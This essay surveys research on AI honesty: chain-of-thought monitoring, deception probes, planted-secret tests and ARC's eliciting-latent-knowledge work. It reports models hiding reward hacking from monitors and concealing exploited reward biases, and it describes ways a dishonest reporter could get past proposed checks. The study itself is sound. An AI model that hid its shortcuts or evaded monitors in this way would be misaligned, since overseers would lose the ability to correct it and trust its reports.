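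In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. The share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The run did not contribute to any released model.

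From these numbers, silent shortcuts seem to have roughly quadrupled. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The calculation is rough because Google measured the features of solutions and the silent share separately. But anyone judging progress by the reasoning alone would have seen discussion of hacking fall by more than half and thought the training was working.

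In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence.

Of all these results, Google's separates the two kinds of model most clearly. Researchers could recognize the shortcuts in the solutions, so they could check without relying on what the model wrote, and the model moved toward satisfying its judge. But it did so because the judge punished openness. This resembles the SmartVault with ten wrong labels, and is little evidence about the tie when every label is correct. Written reasoning also differs from an answer to a question, since a model that leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning might still have admitted it if asked.

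OpenAI had run a similar test on purpose. *CoT Monitoring*, its March 2025 report, found that a weaker model caught reward hacking far better when it could read another model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs. The researchers then used this monitor in training. Light training produced a more capable and better-aligned model, but with heavier training the model kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions from the monitor. Similarly, students in the weak-to-strong experiment first learned the task and then the teacher's mistakes. In both cases, a flawed judge was useful up to a point, and nobody could have found that point from the judge's scores.

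*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, gives some idea of when training a model against a lie detector reduces deception. The detector had to catch a high proportion of lies, the model had to learn from examples it had not just produced itself, and a strong penalty had to keep it close to the model it started from. Otherwise, the model could learn to evade the detector. Prosaic researchers can fairly count this as progress, because it turns a general worry into settings that developers can adjust. But the most important setting is the proportion of lies the detector catches, and developers can only measure that on lies they already know about.

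It may be better to have no judge for the model to satisfy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, which needs neither labels nor a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three improved. This might have repaired some of the damage in Google's run. But it does not reward truth. Suppose a model reasons that a person watching the footage would think the diamond was safe, and then answers "safe". Its reasoning predicts its answer perfectly, so it would earn the full reward. A person who read the reasoning would see that the model based its answer on what a viewer would think, but only if the model wrote that down.

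It is uncertain whether developers will still be able to read such reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at this before a test for it existed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, found in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) connects this to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as their developers intended. Google could tell that its model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts because they were visible in its solutions. If a future model's shortcuts are too subtle to recognize in its solutions and it doesn't mention them in its reasoning, researchers will have to look for them in its activations.

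## Whether a model's internals show what it believes

Activations can show whether a model is honest only if researchers can distinguish what the model believes from what it expects people to believe. In the SmartVault thought experiment, a predictor that simulates its human judges may represent both that the diamond is gone and that a viewer would think it is safe. A probe could detect either representation, and it would look equally accurate either way on scenes that people understand.

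### Searching for truth without labels

Collin Burns's search for features that obey the rules of logic is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe how it works:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
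2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Do the same for many questions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the equivalent for "No". This should remove the effect of the final word, so that the main difference left within a pair is that one text is true and the other false.
4. Train a probe that turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call the two numbers p(Yes) and p(No), the probabilities that each text is true.

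Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [min(p(Yes), p(No))]²

The part before the plus sign is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The part after it is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, a probe might produce any of these pairs:

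| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers the question by averaging p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). This gives 0.85 in the top row, so the answer is "Yes", and 0.15 in the bottom row, so the answer is "No", even though both rows have the same loss. CCS can sort texts into two groups, but the loss does not show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the method by whichever choice of true group gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. They also suggested a way to choose without knowing them.

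"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the models' internals held information about the answers that CCS missed.

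When UnifiedQA was given a prompt full of wrongly answered questions, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA may have copied the prompt's errors while still representing the correct answers internally, or the unusual format may have lowered its accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that a prompt full of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on models, which supports the second explanation.

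### Features that pass for truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to the truth of the answer. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so p(Yes) is 0 and p(No) is 1. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even though the probe wrongly answers "No".

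The proof shows that such probes would have a perfect loss, but not that training would find them or that they could be simple. As with Friedl and colleagues' theorem, the outcome depends on inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, had learned to sort the prompts perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed".

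Real datasets don't look like this, so the researchers tried a more realistic test. They added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes mostly detected her opinion, not whether the review was positive. Even this result is ambiguous, because a probe could have detected only whether the word "positive" appeared twice.

Another experiment is closer to the human simulator case. The model read examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. It then saw a new text on which Alice had given no opinion. For texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. Two simpler methods that don't use labels usually gave the right answer here, although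 they had followed Alice when her opinion was in the text.

CCS seems to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method relies on an implicit assumption that this feature will be knowledge. Adding more rules of logic would not help much, because any consistent person's opinions obey them too.

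Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's guess that a model has only a few truth-like features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. This seems plausible, but it doesn't refute Burns's idea of using questions that no person can answer to separate the model's own belief from the human beliefs it represents. That idea might work because no person knows the answers, but this also makes it hard to test.

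### Alice's answers and Bob's

The alternative to searching without labels is to train a probe on questions people can answer and hope that it works on questions they can't. Mallen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks. The resulting 96 "quirky" models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, a model given "Bob" is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should label 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

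The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The training labels fit both a probe that detects whether a sum is right and one that detects whether the model will say it is right, because for Alice the two always agree. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

The probes mostly gave the right answer. The best type scored an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best type closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. In later layers, probes sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. The researchers mostly avoided this by using the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as any other on Alice's questions. Choosing a layer this way requires no knowledge of Bob's questions.

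CCS recovered 54% of the difference when it trained on Alice's easy questions. Since it needs no labels, it could also train on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This should have been a major advantage, but CCS recovered only 15% of the difference when trained this way.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what the network's activity looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's. Such a warning would be enough to reject a SmartVault plan. But developers would have to decide how unusual the activity must be to trigger a warning, and honest answers about very complicated plans may look unusual too.

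These results are good evidence for the prosaic side, because the labels fit two descriptions and ordinary training usually found the more useful one. But the labels also fit a third description, "an informed person would say this sum is right", and the test did not distinguish what such a person would say from what is true.

### Probes for deception

Many later probes look for deception instead of truth. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a common design in which researchers give a model pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and train a probe to tell the resulting activations apart.

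Such probes often score well. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to recognize when a model was arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions of these trained to reason. By repeatedly removing the direction that encoded deception and looking for another, they also found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions in a single model. This makes it hard to say that any one probe has found the model's representation of deception.

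*Rift* (2026) is more encouraging. The researchers converted activations into a form comparable between models, and a probe trained on Qwen models then detected deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The probe also worked across languages, even when the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones. Different models may therefore represent this kind of deception in similar ways.

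A detector with a high overall score can still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify things had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If developers checked 10,000 neutral turns and 100 runs with falsification, the 2% setting would produce 200 false alarms and catch about 57 of the runs, while the 1% setting would produce 100 false alarms and catch about 19.

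The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the records afterwards. The probe can't have read Gemini's beliefs, so it must have detected signs of falsification in the record. Such a probe is useful for monitoring but won't help if the record contains no such signs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often failed on new types of lie in an earlier benchmark, particularly lies that nobody could infer from the transcript alone. ARC is worried about lies of this type.

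Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to find out whether a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Researchers need cases that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and several problems make this labeling difficult.

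Some deception is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what the other players believe. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably more like the opossum. A detector that catches one kind of deception may miss the other.

A model may also think it is writing fiction. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Some of the answers that MASK counted as lies may therefore have been fiction.

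Prompts can change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. A test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore penalize an honest answer.

Researchers could label a model's responses as honest or deceptive using its written reasoning, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but it labels any deception that doesn't appear in the reasoning as honest, so a detector that recognized only written plans to deceive would look perfect.

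Planting a false belief in the model doesn't avoid these problems either. Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents that present a false claim as true, but the model doesn't always come to believe the claim, so they still have to check. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. Cooney and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to lie.

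A probe for deception might have nothing to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks without any internal feature that represents them. Researchers will have to find out by experiment whether deception in language models has a common internal cause.

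Even a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss the human simulator, which can give false answers without planning to mislead anyone. Solving ARC's problem requires detecting statements that the model knows are false. Smith and colleagues think such statements are easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes.

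### Secrets that researchers planted

Smith and colleagues see more promise in planting facts that affect what a model does as well as what it says. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with three kinds of model:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. This design came from an earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).
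- A model whose advice always suits a woman, or always suits a man, but which denies knowing the user's gender.
- A model that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction was.

The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret. For example, the model with the secret word chose that word when they let it give hints about any word. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

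Some of the techniques use the models' activations. One, the logit lens, shows which words a model would be most likely to output next if its computation stopped at a middle layer. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that people can interpret separately. Both consistently helped the auditor.

But the most effective technique for all three kinds of model used only text. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This worked even though they had trained the models not to give their secrets away. So on one of the few tests that compared the two approaches directly, a behavioral method did better than reading internals. That is some evidence against the view that behavioral research is wasted because researchers should be reading internals instead. However, the technique works only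 if the model could put the secret into words and something is stopping it. A human simulator might complete "The diamond is actually" with whatever a person would believe.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same secrets to test a more general way to read a model's internals. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers trained theirs on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, as well as predicting the words before or after the ones the activations came from.

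The oracle needs only a single question and was not trained on activations from a secret-keeping model, yet it outperformed the best earlier techniques that read internals. It usually failed to name the secret word, but it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It did at least as well as the best text-only technique on two of the three kinds of secret.

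An activation oracle is a lot like ARC's reporter. It also learns from a score on its answers, so the direct translator and the human simulator again score equally well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answers from the text alone. In the SmartVault, such an oracle would work out what the camera was going to show and answer as a viewer would. The secret word does not appear in the text, so when Karvonen and colleagues' oracle finds it, that is some evidence that the oracle does more than reconstruct text.

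### Training a model to report on itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself to report on its answers. They added a small set of weights and switched them on only after the model had answered. With these weights on, the model acts as an "honest persona" that reviews the answer and ends with a pass or a fail. Because the weights are off while the model is answering, training them can't affect its ordinary behavior.

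They tested this on a copy of a model that Anthropic had designed as a challenge for auditors. Its makers had invented biases for the system that scores answers in training, such as favoring answers that mention the populations of countries. The makers taught the model to exploit these biases and never admit doing so.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the extra weights | 0.0% | 100.0% |
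| An ordinary model that saw only the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The honest persona often named the particular bias, and it did about as well when its training left out every topic related to exploiting scores. On a different model, it beat simple probes by 90.6% to 81.0% on topics that neither had trained on. But it was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent a made-up statistic as false, in which case the honest persona had no belief to report.

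In the middle row of the table, an ordinary model caught nearly half of the biased answers, which Dietz and colleagues describe as undetectable from the outside. The rest of the improvement seems to come from knowledge inside the trained model. But the model may only know which biases exist, and that would let the persona check an answer against a list of them, as an outsider could. This would still uncover a hidden fact, but it would reveal little about why the model wrote what it did.

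Dietz and colleagues recognize the risk that a persona trained on someone else's reviews will learn to predict the reviewer. To reduce this risk, they gave the model that wrote the training reviews responses to both a neutral prompt and a prompt designed to cause misbehavior, and told it which was which. Nobody could get this information from the answer alone.

They also tried to measure the problem by pairing answers with the wrong prompts. This reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a persona trained on its own model's answers, and by 4.5 points for a persona trained on another model's answers, which it could not remember writing. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning and call the estimate approximate. By that estimate, about half of the effect came from clues that an outside reviewer could have used.

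### A method that needs the answer first

MechELK shows how a test of latent knowledge can go wrong. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, describe it as a way to find knowledge in a model's internals and bring it out. For each question, it does the following:

1. It compares the features that are active when the model reads the correct answer with those that are active when it reads wrong ones. It also finds the layer where copying in activations from the correct answer most increases the chance that the model will give that answer.
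2. It keeps the features that make the correct answer more likely when it strengthens them.
3. It strengthens those features and records what the model now answers.

Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer to 82.3% of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 74.2% for CCS. On a set of scenarios about deceptive models, the figures were 81.2% and 67.3%.

Every step of MechELK before the last uses the correct answer, so people would have to know whether the diamond was still in the vault before they could use MechELK to find out. If they entered the wrong answer, the same steps would look for features that made the model more likely to give that answer. The comparison with CCS is also unfair, because CCS uses no answers in training.

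Park and colleagues' definition of latent knowledge has a similar problem. They count a model as knowing an answer that it doesn't give if some weighted sum of its activations ranks that answer above the others. Their example has four possible answers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers, for any answer, even a false one, there is nearly always a weighted sum that ranks it highest. The definition would make sense only if the same weights had to work for many questions, including some not used to choose them.

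### When someone already knows the answer

MechELK is unusual in using the answer as an input, but in all of these tests somebody knew it:

| Test | What the method had to find | Who already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Answers to ordinary questions, such as whether a review was positive | The people who labeled the questions |
| Mallen and colleagues | Right answers that the model had learned not to give | The researchers |
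| *AgentDecept* | Whether an agent had falsified something | The judge who labeled the record |
| Cywiński and colleagues | A word, a gender or an instruction | The researchers who chose the secret |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The same secrets | The researchers who chose them |
| Dietz and colleagues | Biases that the model was exploiting | The people who invented the biases |
| Park and colleagues | Answers to questions with known answers | The researchers, who supplied them to the method |

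Researchers can test a method for reading a model's beliefs from its internals only on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a method that finds what a well-informed person would say will score as well as one that finds what the model believes. Questions about common misconceptions can separate the truth from popular opinion, but not from expert opinion, because experts wrote the answer key.

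Planted secrets are a better test, because a method can't work out that the secret word is "gold" from what people generally believe, so it must be getting something from the model. But "gold" is a single word for a familiar thing, and the model learned it from examples that researchers made for the purpose. What a SmartVault predictor knows about a very complicated plan might be spread over thousands of details, with no simple human concept for it. CCS also depends on the model actively working out whether a statement is true, and Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when models do this.

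Planted knowledge may also be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow subject can leave strong traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this in the models with the secret word and the secret gender by mixing ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* proposes studying models that already censor some of what they know, so that nothing has to be planted. These secrets are more natural, but people still know them.

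The tests are still useful, although, like ARC's counterexamples, they are more informative when a method fails than when it passes. A method that can't find a word its own developers planted is unlikely to find something that no person knows, and researchers can discover such a failure in days. The "Banana" and "Shed" experiment alone showed that a high score for CCS did not mean it had found knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues offer it and their other experiments as checks for later methods.

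A method that passes may also be useful. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe doesn't have to be more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a probe indicates that the diamond is gone, but people and the model's answers indicate that it is safe, the disagreement is a reason to check again.

Smith and colleagues think detectors trained on simple cases may turn out to work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody could show that the detectors were working. Developers are unlikely to delay a product because of an alarm from a detector that has only been shown to work on role-play and planted secrets.

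Researchers could get somewhat closer to ARC's problem by testing probes on questions that nobody can answer yet but that an experiment or a calculation will soon settle. They could record what a probe finds in the model and what experts expect, then compare both with the correct answers once those are known. If the probe was usually right where the experts were wrong, it would be hard to argue that it had only found human opinion. The test would still not cover facts that people never get to check, such as whether a plan has fooled every camera in the vault.

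## Whether a worst-case solution can be found

Researchers can test honesty methods only on facts that somebody knows or will soon learn. A worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would also cover facts that people never get to check. If researchers could realistically find such a solution, people who work on behavioral methods might do more good by helping. If not, their work is much harder to call wasted, because there may be no better alternative. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been looking for a solution since 2021.

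### Looking for better labels

Christiano and colleagues played several rounds of their game between a builder and a breaker. The breaker won the first round because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people know what happened. The builder therefore needs training questions that the two reporters answer differently and whose correct answers somebody knows.

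One way to get such questions is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9 and labels the scene "tampering". The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

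But another bad reporter would still match the labels. It could simulate a person who checks all 100 weaknesses, or as many as its computing power allows. In the operator's scenes, it would make mistakes only when the predictor had missed the tampering, and the translator would make the same mistakes. It would fail later, when a stronger AI corrupted the camera's memory using a physical effect that no person knew about.

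To help people learn about such effects, the builder next proposes training AI assistants, through debate or similar methods, to do science and explain the results. A better-informed operator could then stage and label tampering that nobody would have understood before. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as intended. The breaker objects to the cost, because training a network may be a more efficient way to discover things than doing science, even automated science. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers on a limited budget would then have labels that reflected less than the vault's AI knew, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed people they could afford would match every label.

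ARC counts this as a failure because it wants a competitive method, one that adds little to the cost of training. Its case against debate and amplification (a related method in which AI assistants help a person by working on parts of a question) rests on this requirement. Someone who only wanted to protect a diamond could ignore the requirement. If an ordinary vault AI cost $1 million to train and one with a well-informed reporter cost $5 million, the owner of a valuable enough diamond should pay the $5 million. The owner could also have the assistants debate each plan before the vault AI carried it out, and reject any plan that people could not understand.

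The requirement makes more sense for companies in a race. ARC worries that if searching for incomprehensible plans works very well, somebody will build an AI that does it, whatever the risks. How the extra cost grows also matters. Developers might accept paying five times as much, but if the multiple rose with every generation of AI, they would eventually be unable to afford it.

Still, this objection concerns what people will pay for, and it doesn't show that the method would give dishonest answers if they paid. A law requiring every developer to bear the cost would weaken the objection considerably. But paying would not guarantee success, because ARC had set aside every other problem with debate.

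The builder's next idea, imitative generalization, is meant to avoid the extra cost. Developers use machine learning to search for changes to people's picture of the world, and score each change by how well people who adopted it would predict the camera footage. The highest-scoring picture should contain whatever the vault's AI could have learned on the same budget, and people could use it to label the scenes.

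The breaker's case this time is an ontology mismatch. The model of the world that predicts best may not contain anything called a diamond or a robber. Similarly, if aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, we could use it to predict everything, but we would still have to work out which parts of it were us and our diamonds. Christiano and colleagues think the right match between parts of the model and our concepts might be obvious once found, but they could not describe how people would recognize it in every case. A search for any match that agrees with human labels might find the human simulator again.

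### Penalizing the human simulator

ARC then looked for ways to penalize the simulator but not the translator. These methods are not purely behavioral, because they depend on how the reporter works as well as what it answers.

The simplest way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator is to penalize complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of how a person sees the world, while the translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so the penalty should favor the translator unless that mapping is very long. But the breaker can make the mapping as long as necessary by imagining a bigger and stranger predictor. The simulator's size doesn't depend on the predictor. If it takes a million numbers to write down, a translator that takes ten thousand for a simple predictor might take a billion for one that describes the world as fields and particles.

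Developers could penalize computation time instead. To answer even one question, the simulator must work out what a person would conclude from the footage, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A bigger predictor takes more searching, but it also makes more inferences that the translator can reuse. The breaker replies that working out a person's conclusions may be fairly easy in the training scenes. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but the translator couldn't make those either. The penalty would work only if the training data included enough scenes that were hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. ARC could not rule out that someone could construct such a dataset.

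A variation is to penalize a reporter for relying on the later steps of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator needs the prediction of what the camera will show at the end. However, what people will believe is sometimes settled before what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the theft hasn't happened yet. The penalty would then favor a reporter that answers "safe" at that point, before the predictor has worked out whether the diamond is stolen.

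The last of these penalties is for inconsistency. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but the edge of the photograph over the lens is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that scene, and people who compared the answers might become suspicious. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to make its answers agree wherever people could check.

ARC had the least confidence in its counterexamples to the penalties on computation time and inconsistency. It thought the computation-time counterexample left much more room for hope than any before it, and called the argument about inconsistency "very far from watertight". The two penalties might also strengthen each other, because keeping a false story consistent across many scenes takes computation. At some point, answering honestly could take less computation than any other way to pass.

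These rounds offer a prosaic researcher some encouragement despite the defeats. Each penalty reduces the range of cases in which training would favor the simulator, even though none eliminates it. ARC said its best guess at a practical method would use many of these ideas.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

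A prize did not mean that ARC thought a proposal solved the problem. It meant that the proposal got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could get around it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening in the world | Vary the answers at random |
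| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | Hide information for the other AI in the choice of answers |
| Penalize answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly | Exploit predictors in which honest answers change abruptly too |
| Penalize reading too much of the predictor | Stop reading once it is clear what people will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Use a simulation of people to do the compressing |

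The best-known of these counterexamples, a reporter that randomizes its answers, defeats the proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary among scenes that look the same. The proposal seems sensible because it favors the direct translator over the human simulator. If 1,000 scenes look equally safe on camera but the diamond is gone in 50 of them, the human simulator answers "safe" every time, while the direct translator reports 50 thefts.

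But suppose a person watching would think there was a 5% chance of theft in each scene. A bad reporter could use the predictor's internal numbers as a random number generator and report a theft in about 5% of scenes. It would also report about 50 thefts, so its answers would vary as much as the translator's. On average, only two or three of those reports would match any of the 50 real thefts.

This defeats only the proposals in the top row of the table, which earned honorable mentions at most. ARC had to make further pessimistic assumptions to defeat some of the others. For instance, when the reward depends on helping another AI, the reporter could pass information to that AI through its choice of wording, or by making up answers to questions that people can't settle. Developers could block the simplest versions of this by restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency.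 The breaker then had to assume that enough details remained unconstrained, such as events on the far side of the moon, and that the reporter could use them efficiently. Similarly, ARC wasn't sure that the bad reporter in the bottom row was computationally feasible.

The prize is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, since it ran for two months and most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered. It does suggest that no easy ideas remained. It also gave ARC counterexamples that seem less and less likely to come up in practice, which is encouraging for anyone who would accept a method that usually works.

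### How the forecasts turned out

In a 2021 report with colleagues, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be significantly closer to either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

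ARC did not find a solution in 2022 and has still not announced one. This doesn't refute Christiano's forecasts, because events with a 25% chance usually don't happen and a solution can exist without anyone having found it. The optimism about 2022 looks excessive in hindsight, unless ARC's later decision to work on explaining neural networks counts as learning why the problem was hard.

More work may also have remained than the rounds suggest, since they concerned a predictor that reasons tidily but in unfamiliar concepts. ARC could not say whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, because real predictors might also contain learned processes that pursue goals of their own.

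### Estimating what a network does from its weights

Much of ARC's later work looks for explanations of why a network behaves as it does. One idea is mechanistic anomaly detection. In an ordinary scene, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the predictor makes the same prediction for a different reason. A method that detected when the usual explanation no longer applied could reject the plan without using a reporter.

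If it worked, this would be a way around the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, describes it as a potential solution to deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explanations themselves.

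An explanation in this sense can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Such an argument might assume that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them. Heuristic arguments can be wrong, but ARC expects each error to have a reason, and hopes to correct the estimate by adding that reason to the argument.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. It aimed to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs. ARC had already studied how to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that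 for any type of network, some estimate calculated from the weights does at least as well on average as sampling.

ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If we check 20 numbers and 8 of them do, sampling gives an estimate of 40%. A mechanistic estimate could start by assuming that the share is about half and that checking one number gives no information about the others. It would then correct only for the 20 numbers we checked and stay at almost exactly 50%, which is much closer to the truth.

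People who trust a reporter after 1,000 correct answers rely on sampling too. They assume its answers to questions they can't check are like its answers to questions they can.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a basic kind of neural network. Its method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution of values at each layer with a few numbers called cumulants, the simplest of which are the mean and variance. It then calculates how each layer changes them.

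A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its first layer computes

a = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) and b = max(4x₁ − 3x₂, 0)

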